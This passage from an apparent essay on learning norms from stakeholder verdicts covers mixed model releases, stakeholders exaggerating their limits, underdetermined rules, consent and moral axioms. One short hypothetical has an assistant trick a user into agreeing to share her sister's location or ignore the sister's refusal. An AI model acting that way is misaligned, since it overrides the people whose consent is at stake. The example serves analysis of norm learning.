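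The assumption fails when someone cares about the mixing itself. Suppose a hospital would accept either of two versions but wants all its patients to get the same treatment, so it rejects every mixture. The procedure for learning a boundary starts with a question about each version. If both answers are yes, it classifies every mixture as acceptable, because a weighted average of two passing scores also passes. The developer could guard against this by also asking about an even mixture. Standards that depend on how much results vary, or that give small probabilities extra weight, can also lead to boundaries that aren't straight. The methods may then misclassify mixtures that users weren't asked about.

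The answers also have to be exact, which is difficult even for an automated test. Suppose the safety team tests each proposal on 1,000 new risky prompts and accepts up to five harmful replies. A mixture with a true harmful-reply rate of 0.44 per cent is within the limit but will fail this test about 28 per cent of the time. Repeated halving makes the problem worse because most of its questions are about mixtures close to the limit.

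The developer can repeat each question and follow the majority answer, as with a household user's mistakes, but this takes many more questions. For 20 questions and an error rate of 10 per cent, Teh and Goldberg's formula requires 19 repetitions of each question to keep the risk that any majority answer is wrong below 5 per cent.

### Stakeholders who overstate their limits

A stakeholder may also answer falsely to get a better result. Choo and colleagues deliberately leave this problem aside, and Teh and Goldberg's results for noisy answers don't cover it. In the example with only the safety team and the hospital, the hospital can gain by pretending to be stricter than it is:

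| Limit the hospital claims | Strict shares that seem to work | Refusals at the largest such share |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (true) | 62.5 to 70% | 9% |
| 8.3% | 62.5 to 63% | 8.3% |
| 7% | None | |

If the developer chooses the largest strict share that works, claiming 8.3 per cent reduces the hospital's refusals by 0.7 percentage points. But people then receive more harmful replies, with the rate rising from 0.44 to almost 0.5 per cent, which the safety team still accepts.

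If the hospital claims 7 per cent, the procedure reports a proof that no mixture works, although both stakeholders would accept many. The proof is therefore only as reliable as the stakeholders' answers. The same can happen when each stakeholder exaggerates only a little. If the hospital claims 8.3 per cent and the safety team claims 0.45 per cent, no mixture meets both claims, although some would work if only one of them had exaggerated.

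What the hospital gains or loses by exaggerating also depends on how the developer chooses when no mixture seems acceptable to everyone. Suppose the regulator, with its limit of 0.3 per cent, is included again, and the developer minimises the number of rejections. If the hospital is honest, the developer can satisfy the safety team and either the hospital or the regulator, so the hospital has a chance of being chosen. If the hospital claims 7 per cent, no mixture satisfies both it and the safety team. The developer then satisfies the safety team and the regulator, and the hospital gets a refusal rate of at least 10.75 per cent.

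Minimizing the squared distances rewards the same lie. If the hospital is honest, the refusal rate is 9.875 per cent. If it claims that its limit is 7 per cent, the best strict share falls from 78.75 to 68.75 per cent and the refusal rate falls to 8.875 per cent, which is within the hospital's true limit. The rate of harmful replies rises from 0.37 to 0.45 per cent, further above the regulator's limit. Feffer and colleagues similarly found that when weights are averaged, one group could pull the average towards its own view by exaggerating.

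The developer can't expose a hospital that answers every question as though its limit were 8.3 per cent by repeating questions, because the hospital's answers will be consistent. The developer could ask for evidence, such as a contract or a policy written before the negotiations. It could also keep the other stakeholders' limits secret, so that the hospital wouldn't know how far it could safely exaggerate. But the hospital may be able to infer something about those limits from the proposals. If it keeps receiving proposals with a strict share of about 63 per cent, it can guess that another stakeholder won't accept less.

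People sometimes state a false limit without meaning to deceive anyone. A hospital manager who is asked "Would this be acceptable?" during a negotiation may take it as "Could you get a better offer?" and reject a mixture that the hospital could accept. The developer can reduce this confusion by asking what the hospital would do if this were the final offer.

### Accepting a mixture that contains a rejected option

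The safety team rejects the lenient version on its own but accepts a mixture that sends a third of all conversations to it. This is consistent if the team cares about the total amount of harm. The team objected that the lenient version alone would produce too many harmful replies, and the mixture produces fewer.

Using a mixture is harder to defend if the team's limit is meant to keep unsafe versions away from users. Suppose the lenient version gave harmful replies to 5 per cent of risky prompts, ten times the limit. A mixture that sent it one conversation in twenty would average 0.44 per cent, which is below the limit. The developer could then release a version that the safety team would never have approved, and the users who got it would face the full 5 per cent risk.

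The linear model can represent an absolute objection. The stakeholder gives a score of 1 to every option they accept and 0 to every option they reject, and their threshold is 1, so they reject any mixture that has a chance of producing a rejected option. If all stakeholders think this way, mixing doesn't help, because they all accept a mixture only if they all accept every option in it. The developer could simply choose one of those options.

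The developer therefore has to find out which kind of objection each stakeholder has. It could ask about a mixture with a very small share of the rejected version, and it should say that the mixture contains that version. A safety team that sees only an average of 0.47 per cent might accept a proposal that it would refuse if it knew where the harmful replies came from.

It also matters whether the random choice happens many times or once. A chatbot has so many conversations that the actual rates will be close to the averages the stakeholders accepted. But suppose the father wants the home assistant to give the sister's exact address to her employer, the sister objects, and they agree to let the assistant toss a coin. If the father wins, the employer gets the whole address. The sister accepted the coin toss as a fair way to settle the argument, but she may still find the message unacceptable.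 An assistant that recorded her agreement as a yes to the message would learn a rule she doesn't hold.

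## What verdicts on cases cannot say about norms

An honest answer can mislead the assistant, as the sister's yes to the coin toss did. Asking her again wouldn't help, because she had made no mistake. Even correct verdicts leave out people's reasons, the events that led to an outcome, and what to do when every option is bad. They also leave open whether people are right to accept the outcomes they do.

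### Different rules behind the same answers

Suppose that the user has judged twenty requests from her sister's employer. She accepted the messages that her sister had agreed to and rejected the rest. As it happens, whenever her sister agreed, the employer was planning a delivery route, and whenever she did not, he was checking whether she was really ill. Two rules fit all twenty answers:

- Tell an employer where someone is only if that person has agreed.
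- Tell an employer where someone is only if he won't use it against them.

The employer checks up on the sister again but points out that she agreed to this in her contract. The first rule allows the message and the second forbids it.

The assistant can ask the user about the contract, which is a distinguishing case. Her answer removes one of the two rules, but others remain. For instance, a rule that requires agreement until 2030 and never afterwards fits everything she has told the assistant. It could ask her about a request in 2030, but the same rule with 2040 as the cutoff would still fit.

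Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this puzzle about what it means to follow a rule, and Saul Kripke sharpened it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Her past sums fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. She will say that 68 + 57 is 125, but nothing in her past sums shows that 5 would be wrong. Stating the rule in words doesn't help, because her past use of those words also fits more than one meaning.

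Designers of learning systems leave such rules out of the language or make the system prefer short rules to long ones. This deals with the 2030 rule well enough, but the designers' assumptions exclude the odd rules, rather than the user's answers. The rule about employers who use the answer against someone isn't odd. Yet with only six features, the assistant could learn the user's verdict on all 64 cases and never find out that she cared about the employer's purpose.

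A rule can give the right verdicts without capturing the right reason for them. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, compares this to teaching a child that hitting his brother is wrong. A parent wants the child to understand why, but labeling that one act "wrong" doesn't explain it. The best available remedy is for the assistant to ask the user for her reason, though people sometimes give reasons that are too broad.

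### How an outcome came about

The sister's employer may know which district she is in because she agreed to tell him, because the assistant tricked her into agreeing, or because it ignored her refusal. The outcome is the same in all three cases, but the user would accept only the first. The feature "the person has not agreed" applies to the ignored refusal but not to the trick, because she did agree.

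*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) describes a small simulation about consent. A care robot should help a patient only when he wants help. At each step there is a 10 per cent chance that he asks for care and a 10 per cent chance that he asks the robot to stop. Otherwise he gives no sign, and the robot must go by his last request. Someone who saw only a single moment, with the robot helping and the patient silent, couldn't tell whether the help was acceptable.

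The researchers tested inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour how much each situation is worth to whoever is acting. In each of 500 trials, the method learned from 30 correct demonstrations, and the resulting robot still did the wrong thing in 30 to 70 per cent of steps. The method assigned a value to each situation, but the robot's actions could not affect the patient's next request. The same action was therefore best in every situation, so the learned values could not lead the robot to help at some times and not at others.

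The problem is a little easier than the setup makes it look. Each situation also recorded the robot's last action, so after the first request, a robot that kept doing the same thing until the next request would have been right every time.

The designers could add the patient's last request to the description of the situation, and one more yes-or-no feature would be manageable for the home assistant. But they would have to know which part of the history matters, and Kasenberg and colleagues argue that this is almost the same as already knowing the norm. Recording everything would avoid having to choose what matters, but it would require many more questions. If the rules are unrestricted, each possible history needs its own question, and there are 4,096 histories for two moments with six features each and 262,144 for three.

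Kasenberg and colleagues prefer to search for rules in linear temporal logic, the language that Roy and Huang used for sequences of events. For each candidate rule, their method keeps only the history that rule needs. In the patient's case, this is his last request. The list of candidates can still grow very long, as it did for Roy and Huang. The designers must also supply the events that the rules mention. If they record that the sister agreed but not that her employer threatened her, her forced agreement will look the same as free agreement.

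### Permitted, required and already broken

When the user says that sending a message is acceptable, the assistant learns that it may send it, but not whether it must. Olson sorts acts into obligatory, optional and impermissible ones, and "acceptable" covers both the obligatory and the optional. The assistant can separate them by also asking whether it may send nothing:

| Sending is acceptable | Sending nothing is acceptable | What the assistant learns |
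|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Sending is optional |
| Yes | No | Sending is obligatory |
| No | Yes | Sending is forbidden |
| No | No | Neither option is acceptable |

When there are more than two options, the system has to ask the user about each one, because an act is obligatory only if the user rejects every alternative.

The case in the last row can arise even if the user judges carefully. Suppose her sister hasn't come home, and the only person near enough to look for the sister is a former employer who has threatened her. The user finds it unacceptable to tell him where her sister is and unacceptable to do nothing. Both verdicts may be correct, but the assistant still has to do one or the other, so it should ask the user which is less bad. A comparison is enough here because the user has already judged both options unacceptable.

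Something similar happens after a mistake. The assistant must not send the sister's address without her agreement, but if it does, it should tell her. Philosophers call this second duty a contrary-to-duty obligation because it applies only after someone has broken another rule.

Verdicts on whole outcomes can't reveal a duty that applies only after something unacceptable has happened. In the usual logic of obligation, an act is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable world. No acceptable world contains the leak, so "if the address has leaked, tell her" is true in every acceptable world, and so is "if the address has leaked, keep quiet". The user would reject every outcome that includes the leak, so her verdicts fit both rules.

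The assistant can avoid this problem by presenting the leak as already done and asking only about the next step: "I have already sent the address. Would it be acceptable not to tell your sister?" This works as long as the user judges only that step and not the leak itself.

Sometimes the assistant also has to know how bad each remaining option is. Kasenberg and colleagues measure a breach by removing as few moments as possible from the record until the rest obeys the rule. The cost is

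the smallest possible sum of γᵗ over the removed moments t,

where γ is slightly less than 1, so that later moments count a little less and the total stays finite. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the assistant starts sharing the sister's live location without her agreement. If it stops after two moments, the cost is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and if it stops after five, the cost is about 4.1. An assistant that minimised this cost would stop as soon as it could. But sending her exact address once costs only 1, although she may mind that far more than two moments of live tracking. Length is an assumption about what makes a breach worse, and yes-or-no answers can't test it.

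### When people accept a broken rule

People also accept some breaches of rules that they support. In *When is it acceptable to break the rules*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) studied the rule against cutting in line. They randomly assigned 407 online participants to scenarios about a line at a deli, a bathroom or airport security, and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each of the study's 25 scenarios gave a different reason for cutting, and participants answered yes or no to whether it was OK. They also rated how cutting would affect the person who cut and the people waiting, how likely the situation was, and what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in line.

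The shares below come from averages in the paper's appendix, which make sense only if they count the people who answered no:

| Reason for cutting in line | Share who accept it |
|---|---|
| Is diabetic and urgently needs sugar | About 89% |
| Has dropped a soup spoon and needs another | About 85% |
| Has a flight that leaves in 20 minutes | About 59% |
| Wants more tap water | About 56% |
| Wants to buy another soda | About 31% |
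| Has questions about a catering order | About 31% |
| Wants to order a sandwich | About 21% |
| Has a flight that leaves in three hours | About 19% |

Neither "no cutting" nor "no cutting if you want what everyone else is waiting for" fits these answers. Most people let the diabetic customer through even though he wants to buy something, and most send the customer with the catering order to the back even though he doesn't. What happened earlier also matters. The man with the spoon has already waited once, and so has the customer in a related study, described in *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), who got an apple and found it rotten.

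People's verdicts were most closely linked to their ratings about everyone doing the same. The reason for cutting in line and the place also mattered, with verdicts for the airport differing from those for the deli and the bathroom. The expected benefit to the person cutting seemed to make no difference, which is odd because people readily accepted the diabetic customer cutting. But the researchers compared people who had read the same scenario, so they could have missed the effect of differences in urgency between scenarios.

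Awad and colleagues built a model that predicts a participant's verdict from the place, the reason and that participant's own ratings. It was right 78.7 per cent of the time. The abstract describes it as more accurate than standard machine learning, but XGBoost, a widely used method, was also right 78.7 per cent of the time without tuning. Going by the reported figures, always guessing the more common answer would have been right about 58 per cent of the time.

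A yes in this study could mean that the rule doesn't apply, as perhaps with someone who only needs a spoon. It could also mean that the rule applies but the person's need outweighs it, as perhaps with the passenger who has 20 minutes left. In that case, he owes the others an explanation and some thanks. A system that records only the yes can't determine whether the person owes the others anything.

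Researchers who design multi-agent systems also distinguish breaking a rule from acting wrongly. In *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, responsible agents must respect norms but deviate from them when following them blindly would make things worse. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, want agents that can justify both compliance and violation. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a system that observes a breach and then works out what kind of disobedience caused it. The system punishes some disobedient agents but logs the breach as a sign that the rule may need reform. It also punishes trolls, but ignores them when considering reforms.

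The assistant could instead write every acceptable breach into the rule as an exception, with a note of what is owed afterwards. This works for the breaches somebody has thought of. But Awad and colleagues cite evidence that people judge line-cutting fairly consistently even in settings they have never seen, so people are probably not consulting a list. Levine et al. (2024) suggest that people imagine negotiating with those affected and ask whether those affected would agree to the breach. A system that could predict such agreements might handle new cases better than one with a long list of exceptions, but it would have to know what each person stands to lose.

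The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a ban on vehicles in a park to show that general rules leave some cases unsettled. A car is clearly a vehicle, but the word doesn't settle whether roller skates are. An ambulance raises a different question, because it is clearly a vehicle and people would let it in anyway. With the roller skates, there may be no verdict to discover until somebody asks. In that case, the user's first answer is more like a judge's ruling than a report of a rule she already had. The assistant can still ask, since courts settle such cases all the time, but it should record the answer as a decision she can revisit and not treat a later change as evidence of a mistake.

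### What people approve and what is right

Suppose a user thinks it acceptable to tell her sister's violent former partner where her sister lives. An assistant that has learned the user's rules perfectly will send him the address. In the preprint of *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* (2022), Awad and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit, describing their work as about what people think is right rather than what is right.

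Olson (2022) argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that systems need moral limits that don't come from the people who teach them. The paper begins with Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users and that Microsoft took offline within a day because it had picked up their abuse. Tay might have learned better views from kinder users, but only by luck.

The 2025 dissertation develops this argument with the example of Gullible Joe, who believes whatever he hears. His friends tell him as a joke that the moon is made of cheese, and by coincidence it is. Joe is right, but he doesn't know it, because he would have believed his friends even if it were false. Likewise, a system's teachers could easily have been joking, tired or malicious, and it would still have adopted their norms. Joe could check his belief by looking at the moon, but no observation can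 show that an act is wrong. Olson therefore concludes that a system can check a norm only against a more basic one, and that the checking has to end in a few moral axioms.

The system combines these axioms with facts. If harming people is wrong and driving drunk harms people, the system concludes that driving drunk is wrong, whatever its teachers say. When the axioms don't settle a question, it adopts the norms of the people around it.

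Olson taught the system the reverse of 109 norms, 34 of them moral and 75 conventional. Without axioms, it got all 34 moral norms wrong. With seven axioms, it got 28 right and still learned 74 of the 75 reversed conventions, such as slurping soup straight from the bowl. The axioms blocked all the reversed moral prohibitions but only one of the seven reversed moral obligations. A ban on harm forbids every harmful act, but a duty to help doesn't require any particular way of helping, so teachers could still train the system not to help someone who was injured.

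The experiment shows that axioms can withstand bad teaching, but it doesn't show that Olson chose the right axioms. When earlier studies disagreed about whether a norm was moral or conventional, Olson chose the label that fitted the axioms. The argument also assumes that there are objective moral truths, which many philosophers deny.

People also have to write the axioms, so which ones they choose could be a matter of luck too. Olson replies that a short, abstract list depends less on the outlook of one society, but concedes that this may not satisfy a critic. Abstract axioms also give wrong results, as when a ban on harm forbids a surgeon to cut into a willing patient. Olson suggests that the axioms could supply reasons for and against an act and leave the final judgment to a person, but then the limit would depend on somebody's verdict again.

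### Consent, fair procedure and the people nobody asks

The surgeon's case also points to a reply to Olson. The patient's consent is a large part of what makes the operation acceptable, not just evidence that it is. Likewise, if the sister agrees to share her location, the assistant isn't merely lucky to be right, because sending it would have been wrong if she had refused. When a matter is a person's own to decide, their free and informed answer has an authority that a list of axioms can't replace.

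For rules that affect several people, contractualist philosophers such as John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon look to what those people could agree to on fair terms. Everyone affected needs a say, the relevant facts, and the freedom to refuse without being punished. On this view, a fair procedure can give its result authority even over people who would have preferred another. But somebody has to decide what counts as fair before the procedure starts, and a vote can't settle this without assuming that the vote is fair. The procedural view therefore needs some limits set in advance, though they restrict how people decide more than what they decide.

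The assistant can find out whether the user thinks a norm depends on permission. Psychologists ask people whether an act would be all right if an authority allowed it. People tend to say yes about conventions, such as which bathroom a boy may use, but not about hitting someone. Olson proposes this as a test for machines. The assistant could ask the user, "Would this still be unacceptable if your father allowed it?" Her answer would show how she regards the norm, but she could be wrong about it.

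Asking only users also leaves out other people who have a claim to be heard. Suppose the user, her father and her sister all agree that the assistant may track their cleaner's phone while she works. Every method of merging rules or counting rejections would then treat the tracking as acceptable, even though nobody has asked the cleaner. Drawing a random sample of users wouldn't help, because she isn't a user.

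The assistant could identify everyone whose information or safety an outcome affects and ask them too. That would work for the sister, but it would work for the cleaner only if she could refuse without losing her job. It wouldn't work for a small child, an unconscious person, or all the strangers sharing the road with a drunk driver. Someone else has to answer on their behalf, or the assistant needs limits that its users' verdicts can't remove. If those limits are wrong, the people they are meant to protect may be unable to object.
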